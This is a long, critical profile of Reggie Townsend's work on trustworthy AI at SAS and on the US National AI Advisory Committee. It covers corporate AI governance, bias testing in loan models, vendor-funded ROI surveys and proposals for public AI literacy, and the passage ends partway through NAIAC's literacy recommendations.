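# Reggie Townsend on trustworthy AI: his work at SAS and on the US National AI Advisory Committee

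## Reggie Townsend's career and the SAS Data Ethics Practice

Reggie Townsend is an American technology executive who leads AI ethics and governance at SAS, an analytics software company in Cary, North Carolina. In 2022 the US Department of Commerce named him to the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), which advises the president on AI but cannot make rules. He also advises companies on how to govern AI and has presented his views to the Senate.

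SAS dates from 1976 and sells software that banks, insurers, hospitals and governments use to analyse data and build AI models. Its founder, Jim Goodnight, has kept it private, though ITPro's *SAS rejects generative AI hype in favor of data fundamentals* reported in 2025 that it was preparing to go public. The article also reported that SAS earned a little over half of its revenue abroad.

Much of the AI that concerns Townsend is used for prediction rather than chat. A bank may use a model to score loan applicants, and a hospital may use one to estimate whether a patient can safely go home. These models learn from past cases, so if lenders turned away one group more often than its finances warranted, the model may well do the same. Such a systematic skew in the data or results is called bias. AI governance is the set of roles, rules, records and checks by which an organisation decides what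 AI it uses and who is responsible for it.

In SiliconANGLE's *How SAS champions responsible AI with ethical, transparent innovation* (2025), Townsend described his job as making sure that "wherever our software shows up" it does not hurt people. He acknowledged that customers such as banks often make the final decision on loans and credit, and saw SAS's role as advising them.

### From consulting to ethics

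Townsend has a degree in electronics engineering and an MBA, according to his speaker biography on ic.events. SAS says he studied at Southern Illinois University, the Illinois Institute of Technology and the University of Chicago. He worked at Motorola, IBM and Sun Microsystems before joining SAS in about 2015, judging by the dates in a 2026 interview on The Bridgecast, a business podcast. At SAS he ran cloud and consulting services for health care and life sciences. On another podcast, The Health Pulse, he said this work was about "developing opportunities" and finding the best solution for a customer's problem. He still makes the case for ethics largely in commercial terms.

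He described the change at the Brookings Institution's *The Future of AI* (2023), a panel discussion in Washington that April. He had taken only a casual interest in AI until colleagues at SAS introduced him to the problem of bias. He then watched documentaries about it and had what he called an "oh crap moment". As an African-American man, he said, he saw "an opportunity for Jim Crow 3.0", a reference to the laws that enforced racial segregation in the American South until the 1960s. He did not explain the comparison on the panel, but he came close in his *Written Statement of Reggie Townsend* (2023), submitted to a Senate forum on AI that November. He wrote that AI arrives in a world that already treats people unequally and could increase that inequity at scale. He told the Brookings audience that he would rather work on a solution than watch from the sidelines, and that the Data Ethics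 Practice followed many months later.

The Commerce Department appointed Townsend to NAIAC in April 2022, when he was director of the SAS Data Ethics Practice; about a year later he was a vice president. In announcing the appointment, SAS said that EqualAI, a nonprofit that works to reduce unconscious bias in AI, had recently invited him to join its board. EqualAI's president, Miriam Vogel, also chaired NAIAC. Vogel stressed at Brookings that members serve as individuals, although each works for an organisation in the field. Townsend therefore does not speak for the committee, and its recommendations are not SAS policy.

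His responsibilities grew in early 2026. In February, AI Magazine (2026) still listed him as vice president of the Data Ethics Practice. By March he was vice president of AI Ethics, Governance and Social Impact, according to CIO&Leader's *AI Governance Is Not a Policy Exercise. It Is a Leadership Test*. He now leads a larger group that includes the practice, an advisory service on AI governance, a programme on standards, regulation and risk, and teams for accessibility and for AI's effects on society.

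### What the practice does

In May 2022, SAS publicly introduced its Data Ethics Practice as a cross-functional team that would help employees and customers use data and AI in ways that promote "human well-being, agency and equity" (SAS, 2022). In Mobile Europe's *The importance of ethics in the use of AI* (2023), Townsend said the reason for the practice was that SAS wanted one consistent approach to deploying software wherever it does business.

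The team's work includes advising and training SAS staff. According to SAS, Kristi Boyd, one of the team's specialists, concentrates on the pre-sales, sales and consulting teams. In BigDATAwire's *Reggie Townsend Unpacks the SAS Approach to Responsible AI*, Townsend describes an accountability exercise in which employees take cases from their own work and debate what they would disclose about a product's capabilities during a sales conversation, and why they might hold back. The aim is for them to notice an ethical risk as it arises, ideally "at the point of transaction".

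The practice also helps shape product strategy. Townsend told Mobile Europe that his team works with product managers and engineers on features such as data management and "model ops", the running and monitoring of models once they are in use. The team was also identifying common requirements in AI rules under discussion around the world, so that customers who build on SAS could feel comfortable that they would comply. That is a lot to promise, because a lender can still build an unlawful model with well-designed tools and still has to check its own work.

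The remaining function is public advocacy. Townsend speaks widely for AI literacy, a basic understanding of what AI does, its benefits and risks, and how it affects daily life. In 2023 SAS moved its Data for Good team, which tells stories about beneficial uses of data, from the marketing department into the practice. The same year SAS opened a laboratory for ethical AI in health care with Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Delft University of Technology. This work also promotes SAS. The company says a model it developed with Erasmus, which helps doctors judge when cancer patients can go home after surgery, cut readmissions by 50%, but it gives no comparison group for the figure.

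Six principles stand behind all this work. SAS's *Responsible Innovation* has a line on each, which in substance runs:

- Human centricity: promote people's well-being, agency and equity.
- Inclusivity: keep technology accessible and include diverse perspectives and experiences.
- Accountability: look for adverse effects in advance and reduce them.
- Transparency: be open about intended use, risks and how decisions come about.
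- Robustness: operate reliably and safely, and manage risks throughout a system's life.
- Privacy and security: protect the use of each individual's data.

Few people would object to any of these principles, and Townsend does not claim they are original. He told BigDATAwire that much of the language is common to other organisations and that culture "makes the difference". When CIO&Leader asked him in 2026 what sets apart a company that has truly put responsible AI into operation, he replied that it would be hard to find one. Four years after the launch, he said, SAS itself was still "in the process" of turning principles into practice. It had begun with a few "plays", or instructions for particular jobs, which covered how developers may use AI in writing software, how marketers may use it to generate text and how the personnel department may use it in recruiting.

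### How SAS reviews products and sales

SAS calls its internal arrangement the QUAD, for its four parts: oversight, operations, compliance and culture. Oversight checks that the AI SAS builds or buys fits the principles, and advises the company's leadership on sales, consulting, product development and purchases that involve AI. Operations covers developing the technology. Compliance monitors and audits, and is supposed to identify what needs fixing before a product or service reaches the public. Culture covers training and habits.

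SAS has only outlined how a concern moves through this structure. It starts with an employee, perhaps a salesperson whose customer wants a system that could harm someone, and the company then weighs the request. In Axios' *SAS' data ethics chief talks about keeping an ethical eye on AI* (2023), Townsend said a business needs a layer that can assess regulatory, legal, reputational and financial risk before it agrees to what customers ask for. He also considers the moral question of who is potentially most vulnerable, and gave SiliconANGLE the example of a bank making a loan decision or declining credit because it suspects fraud. He said the company faces "tough calls" over whether to deploy a capability in certain parts of the world or sell to certain kinds of customers for certain purposes.

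Hard cases go to an executive committee drawn from several disciplines, which SAS has called its Artificial Intelligence Oversight Committee. SAS says it guides dilemmas "from sales opportunities to procurement decisions". SAS describes the committee's role only as "guides" and "advises", which leaves open whether it can stop a sale that executives want.

SAS employees also ask to use AI tools. According to ITPro's *Public trust has become the new currency for AI innovation*, Townsend told reporters in May 2025 that two employees had written to him within two hours of each other. One wanted to use ChatGPT to plan customer accounts, and the other wanted to use the Chinese model DeepSeek for internal workflows. He did not say how SAS answered them. He estimated that requests at that rate would add up to 40 use cases a month, and that those would be "only" the ones the company knew about. A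 use case is a particular job an organisation gives to AI. Tools that staff use without the organisation's knowledge or approval are called shadow AI. The usual remedy starts with an AI inventory, a register of the organisation's models, use cases and AI agents (systems that take actions over several steps, beyond answering a question).

The committee's one visible product is a policy on employees' use of generative AI, to which the legal department and senior executives also contributed. SAS has published a summary of it. The policy requires a person to substantively review whatever the AI generates, including for accuracy and unintended bias. Staff must disclose their use of AI when the recipient would otherwise be misled, protect confidential information and intellectual property, and respect privacy.

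There is no comparable evidence of what the review of sales does. Neither SAS nor Townsend appears to have publicly named a sale that the company refused or a product that it changed on ethical grounds. The review may still be effective, since vendors have ordinary reasons to keep quiet about customers they turn away, and a good adviser may settle most problems before anyone has to refuse anything. But outsiders cannot tell whether it changes decisions or approves them all. There is more reason for doubt because the same practice helps shape what SAS sells, and Townsend speaks of trustworthy AI as a "marketplace". Even a yearly count of cases reviewed, altered and refused, without customer names, would help outsiders judge.

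Townsend has backed public records of this sort in medicine. *Charting a new course in healthcare* (van Genderen, van de Sande and colleagues, 2024), on which he was the ninth of twelve authors, called for a mandatory public registry of clinical AI. Before hospitals used an algorithm, its developers would have to register the patients it learned from, its intended purpose and its measured performance, but not its code. As one reason, the paper cites a sepsis prediction model from the software company Epic that performed poorly when outside researchers tested it on 27,697 patients, after several US hospitals had adopted it. Townsend and his co-authors expected early registration to reveal negative results that developers might otherwise leave unpublished. The registry would cover algorithms, not a vendor's choice of customers, but the argument for disclosure applies fairly easily to both.

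### Why "trustworthy" and not "responsible"

SAS described the practice's work as responsible innovation when it launched, and in 2023 Townsend still spoke of "responsible AI". By 2026 he was telling The Bridgecast that SAS's term is trustworthy AI. He argued that "responsible" starts a political quarrel before anyone has discussed the technology, because "no one is going to sign up for irresponsible." "Trustworthy" draws attention to the people affected by the technology and whether they will trust it. The European Union, the United Nations and both recent US administrations have also favoured the word, which makes it useful for a company that sells around the world. SAS's page on the subject is still titled *Responsible Innovation*.

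Townsend explains most fully what "trustworthy" requires in his statement to the Senate, under the heading "demonstrable trustworthiness". He says AI providers should be able to detect bias, explain a model's results, let others audit its decisions and monitor its performance, which worsens as conditions diverge from its training data. They should also supply model cards, short standard summaries of a model's training data, intended use and performance, which he compares to nutrition labels. In this sense, AI is trustworthy if its makers and users can show that it works as intended, treats people fairly and can be checked.

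Whether AI deserves trust is a separate question from whether people trust it. People may trust a polished product that has not earned it, and they may be suspicious of a sound one. Townsend's business case, in which public trust is "the new currency for AI innovation", is about winning trust, while his Senate statement is about deserving it. He moves easily between the two, so a listener has to notice which one he means.

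In *The epistemologies of trust*, Broniatowski, Joubin and colleagues (2026), eight scholars at George Washington University, argue that "trustworthy AI" has no agreed definition because the people who use the term start from different ideas of what trust is. They treat trust as a "boundary object", a notion that several groups share but interpret differently. They distinguish four worldviews: the technocratic view treats trust as a matter of measurement, the relational view ties it to human agency and a social contract, the critical view sets it against power, and the pragmatic view treats it as a matter of everyday verification. They call for a pluralism that acknowledges the contradictions between these views without resolving them.

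Townsend's audits and model cards belong mostly to the technocratic view. He draws on the other views when he tells senators that people the industry has left out should help design AI, and that the industry should value their contribution as much as their consumption. But a model card will not satisfy someone who complains that a bank holds all the power in the relationship. It will not satisfy Alexa Alice Joubin, the paper's second author, either. The Elliott School's *The Epistemologies of Trust* (2026) reports her view that trust is not a simple property of a machine and arises between the user and the application.

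Other critics would drop the word "trustworthy" altogether. The Open Knowledge Foundation points out that nobody calls a plane "trustworthy". Trust matters a great deal in aviation, but engineers and lawmakers work with safety and compliance. The foundation fears that talk of trustworthy AI draws attention to the tool and makes accountability a minor item. *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023) defends the term but concedes that it is awkward. If trust is only a belief that a system will perform, "trustworthy" means little more than "reliable"; if trust depends on goodwill, applying it to software looks like a category mistake. Townsend's version avoids most of this problem when the burden of proof falls on the makers and users, who can have motives and answer for what they do, but it is weaker when he speaks of trusting "the technology".

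### The NIST framework

SAS has turned to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards, for a working method. In January 2023 NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance on finding, measuring and managing the risks of AI systems. NIST lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system: it is valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; protective of privacy; and fair, with harmful bias controlled. These can conflict, as when stronger privacy protection makes a model less accurate.

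The work falls under four functions, which NIST names Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Under Govern, a bank that wants a model to screen loan applications settles who may approve the model and who answers for it. Under Map, it writes down what the model is for, whose applications it will score and what could go wrong for those applicants. Under Measure, it tests how often the model errs, and whether it errs or rejects applicants more often in some groups than in others. Under Manage, it decides what to do about the risks it has found, which may mean repairing or abandoning the model, and monitors any model it launches. Govern applies throughout the other three, and the bank repeats the whole cycle as the model or its data change. NIST sets no pass mark. Each organisation chooses how much risk it will tolerate, so two banks could follow the framework faithfully and reach opposite decisions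 about the same model.

SAS has built the NIST framework into its software. In 2024 it released a Trustworthy AI Life Cycle workflow for its own Viya platform, and it later worked with the Data Ethics Practice on an open-source version that does not depend on any one platform (SAS, 2025). SAS says it designed the original to "enforce" the NIST framework, although the framework is voluntary. A workflow can take a team through the steps in order and keep a record that others can inspect, but the record's accuracy depends on the people who fill it in.

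## How Townsend says a company should govern its use of AI

Townsend gives his advice to companies across interviews and conference talks. Most of it involves three questions about any proposed use of AI: "For what purpose, to what end, and for whom might it fail?" He calls them "ethical inquiry" in *Reggie Townsend* (van der Linden, 2026), an interview on the business podcast Scouting for Growth. He says a company that cannot answer them should probably slow down or stop until it can.

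On The Bridgecast, Townsend also recommended SAS's QUAD to other businesses as four pillars of governance: oversight, operations, compliance and culture. He put the pace of change under oversight and the psychological effect on employees under culture. Compliance, which he called regulation, includes the standards a company wants to meet as well as its legal duties.

Although the pillars do not come with a timetable, a company following Townsend's advice would start with oversight and culture, then list everything it does with AI, and then apply questions, rules and tests to each use until it retires that use. One example is a bank that wants AI to screen loan applications.

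### Oversight and culture

The bank first has to decide who is responsible for its AI. Townsend holds that a person always is: "we create it, we're on the hook." He rejects talk of AI as an independent agent because it excuses the people who design, deploy and use it, and because he thinks it would give the designers even more power.

Townsend wants to spread AI governance across the company rather than give it to one team. If it belongs to a compliance officer, he argues, colleagues who already have too much to do will treat it as one more chore, and the officer will probably lose the argument. Spreading the work is also risky, because, as his host Sabine van der Linden pointed out, errors get into large organisations' reports when everyone assumes somebody else has checked. The bank can share out the checking, but it should still name one owner for each use, perhaps the head of consumer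 lending for the loan model.

He also wants boards involved. He told van der Linden that three in four boards had approved major AI investments but fewer than half had set any expectations for governing them. He did not name a source for these figures.

Work on company culture comes early because frightened employees are unlikely to point out problems. Townsend said on a podcast from the software company Workday that when leaders announce an AI project, employees often hear only that jobs will be cut. He advises leaders to be honest and to let employees help decide how the company uses AI. Loan officers may know which circumstances an application form misses, but they have little reason to share this if they think they are training a system to replace them.

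The bank also chooses where to begin using AI. Townsend told The Bridgecast that he would start with repetitive, laborious tasks and expand once people have some practice. "Don't go try to solve for cancer," he said. This suggests that the bank should use AI to sort documents before using it to decide loans. He also warned that senior staff who use AI heavily can make junior hiring look unnecessary, until the senior staff leave and nobody can replace them. At a bank, the senior staff who leave may be the people who can tell when a credit score looks wrong.

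### Why he lists uses and not models

The next step is the AI inventory. When a chief executive says the company has governance handled because it audits all its models, Townsend answers, "show me your work." He thinks these audits are necessary but not enough, because value and risk depend on the use case. The same language model could summarise a meeting, where a mistake wastes some time, and screen job applicants, where a mistake may keep someone from getting a job.

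For the bank, an invented entry in the inventory might read:

- Use: sort personal loan applications into approve, refuse and refer to an officer.
- Owner: head of consumer lending.
- Model: credit scoring model, version 3, from an outside supplier.
- People at risk: applicants, especially those with short credit histories.
- Rules: the bank's lending policy, and lending and privacy law where it operates.
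- Review: monthly, with a date on which permission to use the model runs out.

If the marketing department uses the same model to decide who sees loan advertisements, that use needs a separate entry because it could shut people out before they apply.

Townsend sometimes overstates how much risk depends on the use case. He told van der Linden that risk belongs to the use case and "not the engine". But in an interview with Singh, *The greatest risk with Gen AI isn't the tech, its misplaced trust*, he said harms from generative AI are more likely to originate in the foundation model, the large general model on which other companies build their products. A fault in that model can affect every use at once. The bank therefore needs to record which model each use depends on, so that it knows what to recheck when a supplier changes one. The inventory can also be incomplete, because shadow AI is by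 definition missing from it.

### Who bears the errors

For each entry, the bank asks who is most vulnerable if the AI makes a mistake. Townsend poses this question but doesn't specify a measure, so the bank has to choose one. A common starting point is to compare approval rates across groups.

Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply. The bank approves 600 from group A and 420 from group B, so the approval rates are 60% and 42%. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70, so an applicant from group B is 70% as likely to get a loan as one from group A.

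Under a rule of thumb in US hiring guidance, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate is a warning of possible discrimination. The bank's ratio of 0.70 is below that threshold, and it would have needed to approve 480 people from group B to reach 0.80. But the threshold is not a lending rule, and a bank would be wrong to treat 0.80 as a pass mark.

The ratio shows a gap in outcomes that the bank should investigate, but it cannot show the cause. In one invented case, 600 applicants in group A and 420 in group B would have repaid, and the model approves exactly those people. It makes no errors, and the ratio is 0.70. In another, 600 applicants in each group would have repaid, but the model approves all 600 in group A and only 420 in group B. The ratio is still 0.70, but the model has wrongly refused 180 people, 30% of the applicants in group B who would have repaid.

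The bank cannot easily tell which case it is in, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. It can compare applicants from the two groups who have similar incomes, debts and payment records, and ask officers to re-examine a sample of refusals. Even a model without errors may perpetuate past discrimination if that discrimination lowered the incomes it uses. A ratio near 1 does not show that the model is fair either, since it might refuse sound applicants in group B while approving an equal number of unsound ones.

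The bank then has to use its judgment. It could change the data, move the cut-off score, send borderline cases to officers or drop the model.

### Rules, tests and retirement

The bank then matches the use to its policies and the law. Townsend points out that most companies have more internal policies than external regulations to follow. He told van der Linden that under the EU's AI Act, a company should first work out its role, because a "provider" of AI has different duties from a "deployer". A company that modifies a supplier's AI and sells the result may become a provider, and it can easily miss that change and prepare for the wrong duties.

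An international company can follow each country's rules separately or hold itself to one demanding standard everywhere. Townsend recommended a single standard to Workday, with the AI Act as the model. This is simpler to run, but it means extra work in countries that require less.

Testing and monitoring come under operations. Townsend says the technology must provide sound data management, explanations of results, detection of harm, privacy protection, security and ways to reduce any harm found. He also separates deterministic systems, which give the same answer every time, from probabilistic ones such as chatbots, and generally wants deterministic ones in finance and health. This distinction helps a company decide where not to use a chatbot. It helps less with loans, because a credit model can give the same applicant the same score every time and still be wrong about whether that person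 will repay.

The model card is the main document at this stage. A useful card for the loan model would give:

- its version and maker;
- the people and years in its training data;
- the uses it suits and those it does not;
- its error rates, overall and for each group;
- its known weaknesses.

Townsend told Singh that SAS's software generates model cards automatically. Software can fill in the measurements, but the bank still has to state how it intends to use the model. The card may also leave out the bank's chosen cut-off score, which could be causing the gap between groups, so the score belongs in the inventory beside the model's intended use.

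Finally, the bank retires the use when it no longer meets the need or complies with the rules. SAS treats retirement as the last stage of governance but offers no general rule for when it should happen. Townsend's advice to stop when the three questions have no good answer is also a reasonable test for retirement. It works better if the bank decides in advance which results would make it switch the model off, because a system that still runs tends to stay in use. Before switching the model off, the bank should also check the inventory for other departments that rely on it.

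### SAS AI Navigator and the easy route

SAS sells a product built around this advice, SAS AI Navigator, which it announced in April 2026 and put on sale that October (SAS, 2026). It is an online register in which a company lists its use cases and links each one to an owner, the models or agents it uses and the policies that apply. The register can include AI from other suppliers, so the bank could list a chatbot that runs on Anthropic's Claude or Microsoft Copilot.

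According to SAS, Navigator flags missing documents and gaps in compliance, keeps an audit trail and shows employees which AI tools the company has approved or prohibited. Customers can import "policy packs", which are ready-made sets of guidelines, risk classes and questions. *SAS launches AI Navigator for enterprise governance* (Lagonsin, 2026) names the consultancy Protiviti as one supplier of these packs and reports that customers get Navigator free for six months. SAS warns that the information in Navigator does not guarantee compliance with any law. SAS lists no feature that searches a company's systems for unregistered AI, so the register depends largely on what people and other software put into it.

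Townsend's main instruction to the team that built it was to make responsibility "irresistible". He thinks most people don't want to break rules or hurt anyone, but they are busy and will take the unapproved route if it is faster. At SAS's conference in April, he said that governance "has to be convenient" (Robb, 2026, *SAS Launches AI Governance Tools to Tame Agentic AI in the Enterprise*). For the loan officer, that would mean finding an approved tool where they already work, with most of the form filled in.

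This seems right about shadow AI, which a ban alone is unlikely to remove. It is less convincing for supervisors. Townsend wants an executive to open Navigator, see a smiling or frowning face under the question "How are we doing?" and spend no more than five minutes there. A smile may only mean that the paperwork is complete. An executive who stops there is trusting an automated verdict, a habit Townsend warns about elsewhere. High-stakes uses such as lending probably need some friction.

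### "Human in the lead"

In a statement that SAS published in 2026, Townsend asked for a "human in the lead" when companies use AI. He said people should help design and govern the system as well as use it, above all where a decision is ambiguous or risky. Companies often promise a "human in the loop", a person who reviews what the AI produces before it takes effect, but Townsend says this is not enough and that oversight must not be a "ceremonial checkpoint" at the end of an automated process. SAS adds that people should set the goals and limits and make the high-risk decisions.

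In the invented bank example, the model issues 980 refusals, of which 800 are correct and 180 are wrong. An officer who has to confirm each refusal will find the model right about four times in five and may well stop checking carefully. Townsend calls this automation bias, the tendency to go along with a system because it is usually right. The officer also sees one applicant at a time, so cannot see the pattern across the two groups. A person in the lead, by contrast, would compare the groups before launch, decide which applications the model may not settle alone, and have the authority to turn it off.

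Gibson (2026), in *Trustworthy practices boost companies' ROI in AI*, reported on a survey for SAS in which 97.2% of users said they override AI recommendations in at least some cases. This does not show how many errors they catch, because the most common reason for overriding was that the AI could not explain its decision, whether or not the user thought the output was correct. People who override for that reason will reject some good advice, and they may accept bad advice that comes with a fluent explanation. To find out whether its officers catch errors, the bank could plant known mistakes among their files and count how many they find.

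Either approach is difficult when a company has many automated processes. Van der Linden asked Townsend how one person could supervise 10,000 of them. Townsend replied that a company must find a way to govern all 10,000 or "stop until you can". His answer is consistent, but following it would take away much of the saving that leads companies to automate.

### Whether governance pays

SAS argues that good governance also makes money, and its main evidence is a survey it commissioned from the research firm IDC. SAS's *Data and AI Impact Report* (2025) surveyed 2,375 IT professionals and business leaders worldwide. It measures trust by what respondents say about AI, and 78% said they trusted it completely. It measures trustworthiness with an index of each organisation's investment in practices such as data governance, explainability and risk management, and only 40% reached an advanced level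 or higher.

The index measures effort. A company with thorough procedures and a poor loan model could score well on it.

The report then sorts organisations by both measures:

| | Low trust in AI | High trust in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong practices | 11% (underuse) | 9% (ideal) |
| Weak practices | 45% (laggards) | 35% (overreliance) |

The underusers and the overreliers make up the 46% that SAS says face a "trust dilemma". The high-trust column adds up to only 44%, below the 78% who claimed complete trust, so the table must define high trust differently, but the report does not explain how. The report also concludes that nearly half of companies' AI potential goes untapped. That does not follow, because 46% is a share of organisations and does not measure how much value each one loses. Townsend has repeated this claim. According to Robb, he described the dilemma at the April conference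 as a reluctance to hand control to AI agents, although overreliance was about three times as common as underuse in the survey.

According to *Study*, SAS's press release for the survey, organisations that had invested most in trustworthy AI were "60% more likely" than the rest to report that they had at least doubled their return on AI projects. This is the figure SAS advertises most, but the release does not give the two percentages being compared, which could be 10% and 16% or 40% and 64%.

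A second edition in September 2026 raised the ratio to 15. Gibson reported that 62% of organisations with trustworthy practices had strong or high returns, against 4% of the laggards. The increase does not mean that governance became ten times as valuable in a year, because comparing the two ends of a scale usually gives a larger ratio than a comparison that includes the middle. In its German press release, SAS (2026) went further and said that adopting such measures makes a project 15 times as likely to be profitable.

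Neither survey can show that. Companies that already make money from AI can afford more governance. Good management or long experience with AI may also produce both good governance and good returns. According to the 2025 report, organisations more mature in AI invest more in responsible AI. Respondents also rated their own results, and people proud of a project may rate both its controls and its profits generously. A better test would introduce the same governance in randomly chosen departments before the others, and compare the departments' returns using the accounts.

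Singh raised this objection, asking Townsend how he could show that spending on ethics causes higher returns. Townsend began part of his answer with "Regardless of causality" and argued that better products and customer relationships build trust, and that people buy from brands they trust. That is plausible, but it does not show causation. He then made a stronger argument that does not depend on the survey, saying that SAS has a "duty to care" and that revenue should not be the guiding aim of ethical behaviour.

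### Advice from a vendor

Townsend tells companies to start with an inventory of use cases, and his employer, SAS, sells software for keeping one, called Navigator. The claim that such work is profitable comes from research SAS paid for. Kathy Lange of IDC, one of the analysts who introduced the 2025 report, praised Navigator when it went on sale. Erasmus Medical Center, which tested it early, runs a laboratory with SAS. Lagonsin quoted a doctor there, Michel van Genderen, Townsend's co-author on the health care paper, who called the product "a promising foundation". Buyers still lack an independent account of what Navigator achieves, though these ties don't make anyone's opinion wrong.

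Self-interest may also affect what Townsend leaves out. When Singh asked whether SAS would make its audits of AI models public or have outsiders verify them, Townsend said SAS could not audit other companies' foundation models and described the features of its own software. He did not say whether anyone outside the company would check SAS's own models.

A company can follow Townsend's advice without buying SAS's product. He acknowledged to van der Linden that SAS has competitors and that governance is also a matter of "process" and "people". NIST's free framework covers much the same work. A small bank, for example, could name an owner, list its AI uses in a spreadsheet, compare approval rates and set a date for review.

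## Advising the White House on AI, and the case for teaching the public about it

Townsend's advice to companies is his own, but he was one of 26 members of NAIAC, so the committee's recommendations are evidence of his views only where he defended them himself.

Congress created NAIAC in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, part of a defence bill that became law in January 2021. Under the act, the committee advises on 13 subjects, including US competitiveness, job losses, legal accountability and progress towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most mental work. It sends its reports to the president through the secretary of commerce, with copies to Congress, but the president does not have to act on them.

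According to NAIAC's *Year 1 Report* (2023), the secretary chose the first members from 487 nominations and appointed them for three years. Members are unpaid, must disclose their finances and, unless exempted, must sit out matters in which they or their employers have a financial interest. When they mention the committee in public, they must say that they speak for themselves. Townsend did so at the Brookings Institution in April 2023, adding that this was what "the attorney says we have to say".

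The members came from universities, unions, nonprofits and many of the companies that sell AI, including Google, Amazon, Microsoft, IBM and Anthropic. A recusal rule works best when one member has a private stake in a decision, and is less useful when advice benefits a whole industry. For example, the first action in the committee's first report was to promote the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, which SAS later built into its software. This is weak evidence of self-interest, because the framework is free and Townsend was not in the working group on trustworthy AI. But readers should know who wrote the report, and that Townsend and the committee's chair, Miriam Vogel, had a tie through EqualAI.

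Working groups did most of the drafting. The committee had five in its first year, and each member served in two. The groups heard from outside experts and brought proposals to the full committee, which debated them in public meetings. A separate subcommittee dealt with policing.

### What the committee recommended

The first report, in May 2023, contained 14 objectives and 24 actions under four themes:

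- **Trustworthy AI:** adopt the NIST framework, fill vacant AI posts in the White House and pay for enough staff to enforce civil rights law where AI is involved.
- **Research:** give researchers shared access to computing power and data, and study how AI affects society.
- **Workforce:** collect better data on the labour market and open a federal academy for digital skills. Its first class would have 500 students, who would repay their education with five years of public service.
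- **International cooperation:** promote the NIST framework abroad and found a research institute with other countries, at a cost of at least $60 million over five years.

The committee then switched to shorter papers because AI was changing too fast for an annual report. NIST's *NAIAC* (2025), an archive of the committee's work, lists 19 papers with recommendations, ten from 2023 and nine from 2024. By subject they fall roughly as follows:

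| Subject | Papers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| How government buys, uses and discloses AI, including in policing | 9 | Public summaries of high-risk uses; field tests of police tools |
| Safety and monitoring | 5 | A system for reporting harm from AI; a rapid response team |
| Jobs and public understanding | 3 | A national AI literacy campaign; help for older workers, veterans and carers |
| Science and international work | 2 | AI for research; seats for emerging economies at AI summits |

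NAIAC also published findings and statements that asked for no particular action, including one on existential risk.

In January 2025, days after Donald Trump returned to office, the committee voted in public for a list of ten priorities: the workforce, AI literacy, education, science, health, government, small businesses and nonprofits, AI governance, law enforcement, and "AI for the American people". The last meant useful projects that private companies have little reason to fund.

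It is hard to say how much of this advice made a difference. NAIAC's *Year-Two Insights Report* (2024) sets the committee's proposals beside matching parts of President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. Some matches are close, such as NAIAC's request for a senior AI official in each agency, which the order required. Others are loose. The committee had proposed a new academy, and it counted the order's instruction to identify priorities for hiring AI specialists as a response.

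Even when a government action closely matched a NAIAC recommendation, that does not show that NAIAC caused it. Another task force planned the shared research resource, and NAIAC endorsed the plan. The committee recorded its December 2023 recommendation for an AI Safety Institute inside NIST as "implemented", but the Commerce Department had announced the institute a month earlier. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office.

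### Townsend's part, and his view of jobs

In the first year, Townsend belonged to the nine-member group on the workforce and to another on US leadership and competitiveness. The second group looked at how the government coordinates its work on AI. NAIAC then reorganised, and NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Releases First Report* lists "Engagement, Education and Inclusion" among the new areas of work. Townsend had already told the Brookings audience that he and his colleagues would focus on "awareness and education".

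His exact role in that work is unclear. The literacy paper of November 2023 lists no authors. Several of its web links contain traces of a SAS employee's email account, so a draft probably passed through his company. That does not show who wrote what. By January 2025 the lead member on literacy was Susan Gonzales, who runs AIandYou, a nonprofit that teaches marginalised communities about AI.

Townsend was still listed as a committee member in May 2024. A three-year term that began in April 2022 would have ended in spring 2025, and SAS's 2026 biography of him describes the role as a past one, although some other pages still list him as a member. His departure is hard to date more exactly because NIST provides the current membership only on request.

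At Brookings, Townsend said of jobs that "there will be displacement," and he expected it to affect both service workers and knowledge workers. His examples were cash machines in banks and the machines that have replaced checkout clerks. The number of US bank tellers kept rising for years after cash machines spread, so that example better fits his other point, that AI often takes over part of a job. He said a programmer can hand routine testing to an AI assistant and spend more time on creative work.

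He thought that people would get used to AI as they had to earlier technologies, but that its speed made this moment different. The workforce group's first task had therefore been to find out which skills people have and which they will need. That explains why the 2023 report emphasises labour data, which can seem a timid response to possible mass job losses. Better data would help a government decide whom to retrain and for what, but it would not pay for the training or support anyone who lost a job in the meantime.

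### The fork and the socket

Townsend argues for AI literacy by comparing AI to electricity. Few people train as electricians, but everyone knows not to put a fork in a socket. He wants a similar "baseline" for AI, so that artists, teachers, mechanics and baristas understand how it affects them. He does not want to turn them into computer scientists and said he did not want to be one himself.

He advises people learning about AI to "start from where you are". A music fan might begin with the AI-generated song that imitated Drake and The Weeknd that spring, and ask whether it matters that no human artist made it. When a congressional aide asked how to reach people who already have jobs and may never go back to college, Townsend said the teaching had to show them how they would benefit. He suggested an "ABCs for AI" tailored to different occupations.

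Gonzales gave the same panel a more serious example. She said a lender's AI tool may count the mistakes people make when they fill in a loan application, and that people make more mistakes on a phone. Someone who knew this could apply on a computer instead.

A data science student from Georgetown University pointed out a weakness in the comparison. He said the rule about the fork is "self-enforcing", because anyone who breaks it gets a shock, and asked who would enforce the rules for AI. The loan applicant, by contrast, may never learn that an AI tool scored her, let alone that her typing counted against her. Wiring codes, circuit breakers and inspectors also help keep electricity safe, and they depend little on what the public knows.

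Townsend largely accepted this when another audience member asked who should be responsible for false information from AI. He said it was "both and": people need to understand the risks so that they don't hurt themselves by accident, and enforcement will play a part once there are rules to enforce. That position is reasonable, but it means that literacy protects people mainly where they have a choice, such as whether to believe a chatbot, and much less where a bank or an employer decides for them.

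### The campaign NAIAC proposed

NAIAC's *Enhancing AI Literacy for the United States of America* (2023) turned the idea into a programme. Besides a basic understanding of AI, its definition of AI literacy included the ability to notice when AI is in use. It made four recommendations:

1. Create a national AI literacy campaign. The priority audiences would be students at community colleges and universities, workers, underrepresented communities and adults whose jobs AI is most likely to displace.
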